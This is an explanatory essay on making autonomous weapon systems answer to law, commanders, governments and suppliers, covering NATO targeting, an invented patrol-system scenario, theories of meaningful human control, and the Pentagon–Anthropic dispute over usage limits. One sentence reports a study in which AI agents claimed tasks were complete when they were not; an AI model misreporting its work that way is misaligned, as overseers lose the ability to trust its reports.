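# Making Military Systems Answer to Law, Policy and Social Norms as Well as to Their Operators

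## How integrated weapon systems and their rules are put together

Armed forces usually assemble a weapon from cameras, radars, software, munitions and radios bought from many firms, joining them so that the output of one part drives the next. The resulting integrated system includes the people who work in it as well as the hardware. Several parties have intentions about what it should do. The operator wants to complete a mission, a commander has given the operator orders, a government has signed treaties and adopted policies, and the firms that made the parts may have attached conditions to their sale. A system that responds only to its operator will carry out instructions that violate the commander's orders. It will also carry out a conscientious operator's instruction after the facts have changed and made the attack unlawful. Making it respond to the other parties as well is a problem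 of engineering, law and organisation.

### Weapons, software and people

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, gives nearly the same wording as the common definition in its 2026 yearbook. *Target Selection by Machines*, from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy, treats selection without a person as the core of the definition. A missile that steers itself to a target a person has picked is therefore not autonomous in this sense, however sophisticated its guidance.

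The definition already covers the close-in guns that most navies use to shoot down incoming missiles, as *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out. It also covers missiles that home in on radars and many loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reports that forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and often with a person supervising. It also warns that these practices are becoming less restrictive.

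Governments define autonomous weapons in very different ways. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) compared twelve official definitions. Britain's required a system that understands "higher-level intent and direction", which no machine of the time did. China's required, among other things, that nobody could stop the device once it had started. France's described such weapons as not yet existing. A government with a definition like these can promise never to build autonomous weapons without giving up much.

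On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the United Nations treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, agreed on a common description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It covers weapons and technological components that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by the person operating them. Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" components. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari explains why the change may matter. Under the old wording, a part belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery was excluded, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording allows a looser combination. In a network, one sensor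 may spot a vehicle, another may confirm it and a third unit may fire, and these roles can change from hour to hour, so nobody can say in advance exactly which parts make up the weapon. The group's chair maintained that the meaning had not changed. Sari doubts this, which seems reasonable, since the parts of a network can operate together without any one of them being necessary.

A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or recommends information or targets for a person who decides. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists it separately from autonomous weapons, but the same code can serve both uses. A program that ranks targets supports a decision if a person reads the ranking and chooses, but it is part of an autonomous weapon if the top entry goes straight to a munition.

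A component is any part that a supplier delivers separately, such as an image classifier, a language model or a munition. The operator is the end user who runs the system during a mission. Sari (2026), in a working paper on target selection, notes that the United States defines the operator as a *person* who operates a platform or weapon, so any judgement reserved to the operator is a human judgement. The operator is usually not the person who chose the target.

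### A strike in six steps

In the ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapons* (2018), Merel Ekelhof, then a doctoral researcher in Amsterdam, described a routine mission. A piloted F-16 attacks a military compound at night, in heavy rain and under thick cloud. Its bombs use satellite signals to steer themselves to a set of coordinates. The pilot decides rather little, even though the mission is not autonomous as the debate usually uses the word.

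Most targeting decisions are made on the ground, sometimes months before an attack. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes NATO's process. NATO's council of member states issues political guidance, restrictions and broad sets of permitted targets, which a joint force commander turns into military objectives. Intelligence staff then study how the enemy's forces fit together, propose targets and check that the information on each one is still correct. Other staff check whether each target serves the objectives and whether the law and the commander's orders permit attacking it. Specialists work out which munition would have the desired effect and estimate the collateral damage, the unintended harm to civilians and their property. Finally, a board with legal and political advisers presents the targets to the commander, who approves, rejects or suspends each one. Ekelhof estimates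 that the intelligence branch does roughly 85 to 90 per cent of all this work.

The pilot receives the outcome as a briefing package. It contains a description of the compound, its coordinates, the collateral damage estimate (low, provided the crew follows the planned precautions), the recommended weapons, the aim point and the weather forecast. The flight itself then follows a cycle that Western militaries abbreviate as F2T2EA:

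1. Find. The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the target. Because the coordinates are already in the aircraft's computer, this is navigation.
2. Fix. Sensors normally give a positive identification at this point. Cloud hides the compound, so the pilot relies on the aircraft's systems and on the planners' earlier validation.
3. Track. The crew keeps the identification current. A building does not move, so there is little to do.
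4. Target. Someone has to weigh the law, policy, collateral damage and the risk to friendly forces. The planners have done so. The pilot loads the coordinates and the bomb's angle and speed of impact, either in flight or before take-off, and where the risk to civilians is low may have permission to strike without asking again.
5. Engage. The computer suggests the moment of release and the pilot presses the switch. The bomb guides itself from there.
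6. Assess. The pilot reports on the strike but cannot see the damage, and others may have to collect further information.

During these steps the pilot neither gathers intelligence about the compound nor analyses the law, which raises the question of whether the pilot has meaningful human control, that is, enough control for people to remain responsible for what the weapon does. The campaign group Article 36 holds that pressing a button when a computer prompts it, without awareness of the situation, is not enough. One can answer that the pilot releases a known weapon against a known target and has good grounds for trusting the people who approved it. Ekelhof thinks both sides are wrong to focus on the pilot, because control in such a mission is spread over many people at many moments, and that they should examine whether the military organisation as a whole has control. Philosophers who test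 for control by "tracking" (roughly, whether a system's behaviour follows the relevant human reasons) and "tracing" (roughly, whether someone understood the system and answers for it) also look beyond the operator.

Ekelhof interviewed or talked with more than fifty practitioners and attended exercises, so the account is unusually well informed about NATO practice. The case favours the argument because the target is fixed, planners had time, and bad weather keeps the pilot from looking at the ground, the one thing a pilot might have added. Ekelhof contrasts it with dynamic targeting, in which targets turn up during the mission. The pilot may then receive a few details by radio and may not even know what kind of target it is. The approvals still come largely from elsewhere, but people make them in minutes.

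Many of the limits meant to keep a weapon from simply doing what its operator wants enter the system as data, long before anyone uses the weapon. If a list of protected sites is out of date, a pilot above the clouds has no way to notice.

### Who sets the rules

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, is the layer of rules that no commander or company may relax. States make it through treaties and through practice that they accept as binding. Three of its rules matter most for targeting. Distinction requires attacks to be directed only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule on precautions requires the attacker to do what is feasible to avoid or reduce civilian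 harm, for instance by verifying the target or choosing a smaller bomb. In NATO's process, the collateral damage estimate gives the expected civilian harm for the proportionality judgement, and the commander has to assess the military advantage.

These rules apply to autonomous weapons as they do to any other. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and states disagree about whether one should. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said that existing law applies in full and that Russia saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria wanted the experts' text to become the basis for negotiations. Negotiations did not start at the conference itself in November. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous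 weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that they left its legal status unsettled.

Each government then sets its own policy, which can be stricter than the law or fill in what the law leaves open. American policy, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises, does not prohibit autonomous weapons, but a Pentagon directive requires that they allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This means a person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. The right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation.

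Rules of engagement are the orders of a state or commander on when and how force may be used. They change from one operation to the next and sometimes within one. In a coalition, forces must also follow national caveats, the limits that each country places on its own forces, so one air force may be allowed to attack a target that its ally cannot. Commanders also keep no-strike lists of places that nobody may attack. Ekelhof describes staff checking each proposed target against the rules of engagement, the caveats and the law together.

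Suppliers that sell a language model or a classifier can add their own terms through a usage policy or limits in the contract. These terms bind the customer who accepted them, perhaps a ministry or a larger contractor, but the operator may never have read them. Such terms have already led to a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service has a separate report on the dispute for American legislators.

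Social norms are shared expectations about what is acceptable in war, and nobody in particular sets them. One is the widespread objection to letting a machine decide to kill a person, even when it would hit the right person. The Martens clause, a treaty provision, gives social norms some legal weight by keeping people under the protection of "humanity" and "public conscience" where no specific rule covers a case. Taddeo and Blanchard quote the ICRC's observation that ethical decisions by states and societies preceded and prompted new legal limits on weapons. A norm can therefore matter to a designer years before it becomes law.

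### An invented example: the patrol system

The following system is invented and does not correspond to any real product or operation. The *Field Manual* (2026) from UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, similarly pairs fictional but realistic scenarios with questions about humanitarian law.

An army wants to find and destroy mobile missile launchers, so it sends a patrol system to search a 20 by 20 km area for two hours. One operator runs the system remotely. It has four main components.

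| Component | Supplier | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | A commercial software firm | Labels vehicles in pictures from the air |
| Data-fusion software | A second firm | Combines the labels with other sensor readings and estimates where each vehicle is |
| Language model | An AI company | Summarises reports and proposes targets |
| Loitering munition | An arms manufacturer | Circles, finds the target with its own seeker (a sensor and the software behind it) and strikes |

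The orders forbid any strike within 500 m of a hospital. One supplier's terms require a person to approve each strike. The radio link between the operator and the munition may fail.

Launchers are comparatively easy targets. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls such targets military objectives by nature. A missile or a tank is very unlikely to have become a civilian object by the time the weapon arrives, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by noon. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. The difficulties in the patrol example therefore do not come from an unusual choice of target.

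A restriction that covers little of the search area can still affect a strike when the target is moving. The search area measures 400 square kilometres, and a circle with a 500 m radius around one hospital takes up about 0.8 square kilometres, or 0.2 per cent. But a launcher driving at 40 km/h covers 500 m in 45 seconds, so the operator may approve a strike on a launcher well outside the circle and the munition may reach it inside.

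Planning cannot remove this problem as it could for the compound. Ekelhof's planners examined one building, with its coordinates and surroundings, and approved an attack on it. The army's planners do not know where the launchers are or how many they will meet, so before the mission they can approve only a description of a launcher, an area and a period of time. Fixing, tracking and the legal checks of the target step now happen during the flight, in software from several firms, and any of these programs may lack relevant facts. For example, the language model may have a report mentioning a field hospital that is missing from the munition's map.

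Suppose the link fails after the munition takes off but before the operator approves anything. If the munition is set to wait for approval, the launcher may escape, and the software has only supported a person's decision. If it is set to continue and attack whatever its seeker recognises as a launcher, the patrol system is an autonomous weapon and the army has broken the supplier's terms. The experts' September 2026 description is based on what a system can do, so, read literally, the patrol system could count as autonomous under either setting.

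## What it means for a weapon to answer to more than its operator

Before the patrol system takes off, someone decides whether its munition will wait for approval if the radio link fails. The operator may have no part in that decision, although it can matter more than anything the operator does during the mission. A useful definition of control therefore has to cover people who are nowhere near the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed such a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, and other philosophers and engineers have since built on it. They complained that policy-makers had embraced meaningful human control without a detailed theory of it, so designers could not derive requirements from it.

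They reject two simple tests. The first is whether a person is present and presses a button on cue, which the campaigners at Article 36 also consider insufficient. The second is whether a person deliberately causes the outcome, which someone can do without understanding what the machine is capable of.

### From controlling an action to controlling a machine

The account comes from the philosophy of free will. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for their actions even though those actions have causes, like everything else in nature. They judge responsibility by how a decision came about. So when people hand a decision to a machine, compatibilists think responsibility for it depends on how the people and the machine work together. If responsibility instead required a special human power to escape causation, handing any decision to a machine would destroy responsibility for it.

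In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out a compatibilist theory of what they called guidance control. They use "mechanism" for the process that leads a person to act, and they place two conditions on it:

1. The mechanism responds to reasons. Given a strong reason to act differently, the person would recognise it and act on it in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees someone in the street in need of help, agrees that she ought to go out and still cannot do so fails this condition.
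2. The mechanism is the person's own. She knows that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly react to her because of them. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets this condition and cannot blame the coin. A victim of brainwashing does not meet it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its software and its crew as part of the mechanism through which people act. The first condition then becomes tracking and the second becomes tracing, and they consider both necessary for meaningful human control.

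Fischer and Ravizza's mechanism belongs to one person, so nobody has to ask whose reasons it should respond to. Extending the idea to weapons is bold because hundreds of people share a weapon, and several objections to the account start from that difference.

### Tracking the facts and the reasons

The account's definition of "responds to" draws on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you watch Federer serve for the Wimbledon title, switch off the television and conclude that he has won. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final, which Federer also won. This year's match later resumes and he wins it too. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but you did not know that he had won, because you would have believed it even if he had lost.

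Nozick therefore requires a belief to follow the fact in both directions. Let P be the statement that children are present at a target, and M the system that a soldier uses to find out:

- If P were false, M would not report children.
- If P were true, M would report children.

A detector that always reports children passes the second test and fails the first. Both tests are about what *would* happen, so a good record is not sufficient evidence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs without a mistake. Most of the wolves it had learned from stood in snow, and it was detecting the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. The patrol system's classifier could likewise have learned to recognise camouflage netting, in which case it would do well until a farmer covered a lorry with netting.

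A statistical classifier can satisfy the conditionals without being perfect if it is reliable enough for its purpose, but somebody has to decide how reliable that is. Tracking also requires ignoring irrelevant changes. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares it with a thermometer, whose mercury should move with the temperature and stay where it is when only the humidity changes.

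A weapon must track both the relevant facts, such as whether children are present, and the moral reasons of the relevant people. If the people near the target turned out to be young men carrying explosives, those in charge might have reason to change the plan, and the system should then behave differently. A display that omits a relevant fact can keep operators from acting on their reasons. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, reports that the ship's air-defence system worked as intended, but its console did not show whether the approaching aircraft was climbing or descending. The crew had every reason to spare an airliner, but confusion on this point helped convince them that the aircraft was military.

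The definition requires a system to track human reasons, but it doesn't mention the operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore argue that a system can be under meaningful human control without always tracking its operator's reasons, if it sufficiently tracks those of designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers. They expect a self-driving car to follow the traffic rules set by a public authority, even if its driver interprets those rules differently. By the same reasoning, a munition that rejects an operator's command to strike 300 m from a hospital is still under human control, because it is tracking the reasons of the commander who issued the 500 m rule.

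Designers can also make tracking easier by changing the surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control in a lane without cyclists. Militaries have done much the same by confining autonomous weapons to places without civilians, where a weapon has fewer morally important facts to recognise.

### Tracing the outcome to a person

A drunk driver who causes a crash may be unable to choose responsibly at that moment, but we still hold the driver responsible because responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. The second condition applies this idea to many people and machines at once.

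In a split-second emergency, a pilot is supposed to defer to the aircraft's collision-avoidance system, though the pilot can override it. A pilot who never checked beforehand whether the system would allow the right response may be responsible for a collision that was unavoidable by the time the emergency arose. But pilots rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them was careless and the pilot did everything properly, responsibility lies with the careless person. Designers therefore have a duty to make it possible for users to check in advance whether the system will allow the right response.

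For a system to meet the tracing condition, at least one person involved in its design or use must satisfy two requirements together:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold its effects against them.

Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that accountability should not be treated as an element of control because it matters only after an attack and does not affect how the weapon behaves. Her objection is fair when applied to punishment, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing mainly for its effect before an attack. A person who knows the weapon's weaknesses and expects to answer for them has the ability and a motive to prevent harm.

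### Reasons near the act and reasons further back

An action usually has several reasons behind it. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, quoted in Veluwenkamp (2022), describe a car steering right. The driver wants to leave the motorway to get home and go to bed early, so as to do well at work the next day. They arrange such reasons on a scale from proximal to distal. Proximal reasons are usually simple and close to the act in time, while distal reasons are broader and further back. In the patrol system, the operator's intention to hit a particular launcher is proximal. The commander's aim of stopping missile attacks is more distal, and government policy and the legal protection of hospitals are more distal still.

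A system can satisfy its operator with each decision and still fail to meet wider obligations. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) gives the example of an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. It has a good reason for each refusal, such as a full diary or an unfamiliar name. But by the end of the week, most of the people it has turned away are students, whom the head is committed to supervising. Similarly, a target-ranking program could propose strikes that each respect the limit on civilian harm but nearly all fall on the same district. An operator who approves them one at a time would not see the pattern.

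Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge write down the distal reasons in advance, in a document called a normative agenda. The agenda states the system's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. The person later inspects what the system did and revises the agenda. The proposal is philosophical and has not been tested. They also cite a study in which some working AI agents reported tasks as complete when they were not, so inspection cannot rely on the system's own reports.

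Distal reasons influence a weapon through operations and design. In operations, planners choose the targets, the area and the munition, as they did for the night attack on the compound. In design, engineers determine what the sensors can distinguish and which commands the software accepts. Planners need to understand the machine to set sensible limits for it, and engineers can make it responsive to orders and laws only if someone has explained these to them.

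Considering both levels also helps after something has gone wrong. If a weapon kills no more civilians than the planners had accepted, investigators should question the planners first. If it stays inside its permitted area but kills many more than the planners expected, investigators should also ask what the designers built and what they told the planners.

A plan can plausibly confine a fully autonomous weapon well enough to make its autonomy harmless when the target is a building with known coordinates. This is much less plausible for moving launchers, where limits on the weapon depend more on its design.

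### Five tests for the patrol system

Nozick's conditionals can serve as a checklist. The table lists one hypothetical change for each party, to test how the patrol system would behave.

| Party | Suppose that ... | The system tracks this party if ... | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | the operator withdraws approval while the munition is circling | the munition breaks off | the radio link is down |
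| Commander | the commander widens the hospital rule from 500 m to 1 km | the munition holds fire on a launcher 800 m from the hospital | the planning software has the new distance and the munition has the old one |
| Government | a new policy forbids any strike without a person's approval | the option to continue after a lost link disappears from every unit | the ministry issues the policy and nobody changes the software |
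| Supplier | the army no longer wants a person to approve each strike, but the supplier's terms still require it | the system still waits for approval | the terms exist only in the contract |
| States that made the law | a bus full of civilians stops beside the launcher | the munition holds fire, or someone reassesses the strike | the seeker recognises launchers and nothing else |

The first four rows change what somebody wants or has ordered. The last changes a fact that bears on proportionality.

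The supplier's row has to be more complicated than the others because the commander may also want the system to wait for approval. The system would then wait whether or not the supplier required it, so its behaviour would match the supplier's terms without depending on them. We can tell whether the terms have any effect only when the army and the supplier want different things. Good behaviour while everyone agrees is therefore weak evidence that a weapon responds to what any particular party wants.

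Each test that requires a munition to hold fire also needs a reverse test in which it may strike, because a munition that never strikes would pass all the hold-fire tests. For example, if the commander reduced the distance back to 500 m, a system that tracked the order would again be free to attack the launcher at 800 m.

### Whose reasons, and which reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the account does not say whose reasons count. Deciding which reasons are relevant means deciding which norms the system should follow, and people who agree on the definition of tracking can still disagree about that. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask how to identify the relevant human in a given situation. They suggest that designers write down a "moral operational design domain", the range of situations in which a system both can and ought to operate. A hammer, for example, can injure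 a person, but its proper domain is nails. Writing the domain down is useful, but somebody still has to choose what goes into it.

One can defend a definition of control that does not specify who or what a weapon should track. A definition should let us say that a weapon tracks its commander but ought to track the law instead, which it could not do if it had already settled the question. But leaving the question open also lets an army call almost any weapon controlled by choosing a convenient list of relevant people. An outsider learns little from the claim that a weapon is under meaningful human control unless the army names those people.

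A system can also track bad reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it anyway, for military advantage. They judge the weapon to be under meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly to blame. Control in their sense is necessary for acceptable use but not sufficient.

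Making a weapon answer to lawmakers as well as its operator helps, but a weapon that followed the law perfectly could still do serious moral wrong. Linda Eggert, a philosopher at Oxford, observes in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (Schraagen, 2024) that humanitarian law permits some killing of people who have a moral right not to be harmed. An attack by the side that had no just cause for war may lawfully kill civilians as a side effect.

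Veluwenkamp makes a more technical objection with large practical consequences. Much of the literature asks systems to track intentions and plans, which belong with motivating reasons. A motivating reason is what moves a person to act, roughly a belief combined with a desire. Veluwenkamp argues that systems should instead track normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one.

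The argument goes back to Fischer and Ravizza. A drug addict has plenty of motivating reasons, including the craving, but cannot act on the good reasons for stopping. Fischer and Ravizza's theory can explain why the addict is not in control only if it is about normative reasons, so an account of machines based on that theory must also be about normative reasons.

Suppose the patrol system's operator approves a strike on a mobile crane that she mistakes for a launcher. A munition that tracks her intention destroys the crane, but one that tracks her normative reasons does not, because she has no reason to attack a crane. The normative reading also appears to reverse the verdict on the criminal commander, whose weapon follows an intention that conflicts with the normative reasons.

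It creates a difficulty of its own. Many moral theories hold that normative reasons are the same for everybody. If the presence of patients is a reason for anyone at all to spare a hospital, then a weapon that spares it is not tracking the commander's reason as opposed to the designer's, and tracking cannot show who is responsible. Veluwenkamp sees three ways out:

- Deny that reasons are ever the same for everyone, which means rejecting utilitarianism and many related views.
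- Return to motivating reasons, and give up the support of the theory of responsibility.
- Let tracking settle only whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts, and let tracing alone settle who is responsible.

Veluwenkamp prefers the third option. Baum and colleagues reply that roles can tie a reason to a person. A supervisor has a reason to make time for her students *as their supervisor*, even if the underlying value matters to everyone. They concede that this works only where somebody holds such a role. Armed forces assign roles more thoroughly than most organisations, so the reply suits them well. For design work, the third option still seems simpler, because an engineer can test whether the munition spares the hospital without first settling whose reason that is.

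### Whether each attack needs its own human decision

Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, and others hold that a weapon is under meaningful control only if a person decides on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda has defended the opposite view, that a commander who follows NATO's targeting procedures keeps enough control even if nobody takes part in the final engagement. The commander would use the weapon only where it can be expected to behave as intended, and would be to blame for using it elsewhere.

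Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, and deny that control requires nearness in time or space. But they think Roorda trusts existing procedures too much, because a commander can have an official duty to understand a weapon without actually understanding it. They are closer to Asaro about the robots of 2018, which they judge would not be under meaningful control if allowed to start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment.

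The campaign group Article 36, which introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, called for adequate information, a positive human action to start each attack, and accountability. Trabucco responds that the law of war already requires the information, and that requiring a positive action removes the speed that armies want from autonomy. In a hypothetical scenario, a drone requests permission to strike a vehicle that is about to enter a residential area. The drone attacks while the operator is still deliberating, and six civilians die. Trabucco thinks the public would focus on the operator and overlook the developers and the planner who allowed the drone to strike in remote areas.

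Even when the operator makes the decision, earlier choices about how to present information may strongly influence it. An operator who reads that a target is 95 per cent likely to be hostile may respond differently from one who reads that there is a one-in-twenty chance of killing civilians, although the figures are equivalent.

The best argument for keeping a person closely involved in a weapon's use is that people can refuse. Eggert recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when the early-warning system reported an American missile launch. Petrov judged the report false and, against protocol, did not set a retaliation in motion. Eggert proposes that human control matters because it makes a person responsible for *failing* to stop a harm that they could and should have prevented. If so, somebody must be able to intervene, which may rule out autonomy in weapons altogether.

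Petrov had some reason to doubt the machine, but the patrol system's operator may see only a summary from the language model and a position from the fusion software. If both are wrong, her approval will probably be wrong too, although it would satisfy the supplier's terms. A late human decision protects people when the person can learn something the machine missed, for instance from a live picture or a call to a nearby unit.

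### Command in place of control

Some military researchers would drop the word "control". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, take it to mean direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. They point out that an enemy can jam the link this control depends on, and that waiting for the operator wastes the machine's speed. The expert group in Geneva has moved to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

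Hepworth and colleagues take their alternative from mission command, the philosophy that NATO and many Western armies profess. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the desired end state and the limits, and leaves the method to subordinates. Subordinates owe the commander "disciplined initiative", which means acting independently within the commander's intent. Hepworth and colleagues want to extend this relationship to machines, but they admit that it does not transfer completely. For example, a commander can have confidence in a machine, but mutual trust is impossible.

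The disagreement is partly about what "control" means. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of control does not require constant intervention. They treat a commander's intent as a reason like any other, so a machine that follows it while out of contact meets their tracking condition.

Hepworth and colleagues reject the idea of an accountability gap because a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a weapon. The tracing condition is stricter, requiring someone in that chain to understand the weapon and accept that they will answer for it.

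Hepworth and colleagues describe a commander who sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an unmanned vehicle and orders it to report, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour at once, and the commander approves afterwards. They present this as mission command working properly, and for an ambulance it probably is. But a munition that followed the same logic after losing its link would strike without approval, because the commander wants launchers destroyed. A commander who delegates by intent would need to distinguish the limits a machine may relax for the sake of the mission from those it may never relax.

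### A gap that nobody intends

Tracing can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know exactly what a weapon cannot do but feel no responsibility for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine because they lack training or experience. No single person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so a responsibility gap opens.

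In the patrol system, engineers at the classifier firm might know that their product performs badly at dusk but regard the timing of missions as the army's business. The commander takes full responsibility for sending out the patrol at dusk, believing that the classifier works at any hour.

It is hard for a commander to close this gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well trained its operators are. Requiring a busy general to consider all this doesn't ensure that they can. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore ask that a person's responsibility match their ability and authority to control the system.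 By that standard, either the commander must learn about the classifier's weakness at dusk, or the engineers must accept some responsibility for missions at dusk.

How serious the gap is depends on the purpose of holding someone responsible. Eggert points out that punishment presupposes a guilty person but compensation does not. For example, states sometimes owe reparations for wrongs whose perpetrators are long dead. Baum and colleagues defend strict answerability, a form of responsibility between the two. Under it, the person who set a system its task must explain and justify how they did so, even if they were not at fault, because they had the opportunity to take precautions. Both ideas give victims something, but neither ensures that the commander knows about dusk before the strike.

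### What the law adds

The law can hold states responsible more easily than individuals, and it can do so before philosophers close the gap. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held that Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo reparation for violations that included those committed by Ugandan soldiers. States must also exercise due diligence, which means taking the reasonable precautions expected of a well-run government. Saxon traces this duty back to 1872, when arbitrators faulted Britain for failing to prevent the construction and arming of a warship for the Confederacy in the American Civil War. Saxon argues that the duty now obliges states to design autonomous weapons so that people can take part in judgements such as proportionality. But a claim based on due diligence is weaker than one based on the breach of a definite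 rule, because states can argue about what was reasonable.

A commander who orders a war crime is liable for it. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, commanders can also be liable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish by forces under their effective control. Scholars disagree about how this applies to a machine. In *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, the legal scholar Afonso Seixas Nunes is unconvinced that commanders should answer directly for an autonomous weapon's unlawful results when they could not have foreseen them. Others argue that command responsibility cannot arise when a weapon acts outside the commander's instructions, because it has then left the commander's effective control. Whichever view is right, the rule on precautions in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, binds commanders.

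Seixas Nunes wants designers and programmers to be liable too, when they could see that their work carried an unacceptable risk of war crimes. Otherwise, commanders or machines would be blamed for other people's errors. Proof would be difficult, and Saxon expects that in most cases no court will be able to establish that an individual acted with intent or recklessness.

Saxon looks to the polluter-pays principle in environmental law as a way to deal with harm caused by arms manufacturers' products. If courts or legislators applied such a rule strictly, victims could recover damages from the classifier firm without proving that anyone there had committed a crime, and the firm would have a financial reason to tell the army about the problem at dusk.

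## Deciding whose intentions prevail when they conflict

A weapon can respond to its operator, its commander, a government and several suppliers at once, as long as their intentions are compatible. When their intentions conflict, the designer needs an order of precedence, which the tracking condition does not supply. One option is to let the state decide and require suppliers to permit any lawful use. Another is to let suppliers keep their own limits. A third is to place the law above all the parties, so that the machine itself rejects an unlawful order no matter who gives it.

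Hardly anyone argues openly that a weapon should carry out unlawful orders. Governments and suppliers therefore mostly disagree about uses that are lawful, or that the government considers lawful, but that the supplier thinks are dangerous or wrong.

### Letting the state decide

Voters can remove a government, legislators can cut off its money and courts can hold its officials to the law, but none of them can dismiss a company's chief executive. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, told Anthropic's representatives that the Pentagon had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it, as Judge Rita Lin recounts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

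Commanders also need tools whose behaviour they can predict. If each of the patrol system's four suppliers attached conditions, a commander would have to satisfy four sets of terms, written by people who had never seen the search area, as well as the rules of engagement. Suppliers are also badly placed to judge an operation. Lin found that Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into its model. A firm in that position can only guess what a target is, who lives nearby and what the alternatives are.

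Under a rule that permits "any lawful use", the government that wants to do something is usually also the first to decide whether it is lawful. If the operation is secret, a court may never hear of it. A government can also change some limits easily, as the Pentagon can with its own directive on human judgement. And the law may be out of date. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Laws written when officials could read only a little of the information they collected may not protect people now that AI can read all of it.

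Supporters of state control can reply that legislatures exist to update laws, and that a firm acting ahead of them makes policy without a mandate. This is a good reply in an open debate about a new weapon, but it is weaker for secret programmes, because legislators and voters cannot correct what they do not know about.

### Letting suppliers keep limits

A crane manufacturer can state the heaviest load its crane can lift without taking control of the building site. AI companies can defend some of their limits in the same way, because they have tested their models and know some of the ways the models fail. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of "how these particular models behave" and did not second-guess the military's expertise in running operations. The company thought its model could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given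 how serious a mistake would be.

A supplier may also object on grounds of conscience. Most people accept that a firm can decline to make a product it considers wrong. The Society for the Rule of Law has publicised a brief in which former national-security officials support Anthropic. They cite the company's conscientious beliefs about the dangers of certain uses, and argue that the government may not, without a judicial process, punish a firm to make it comply.

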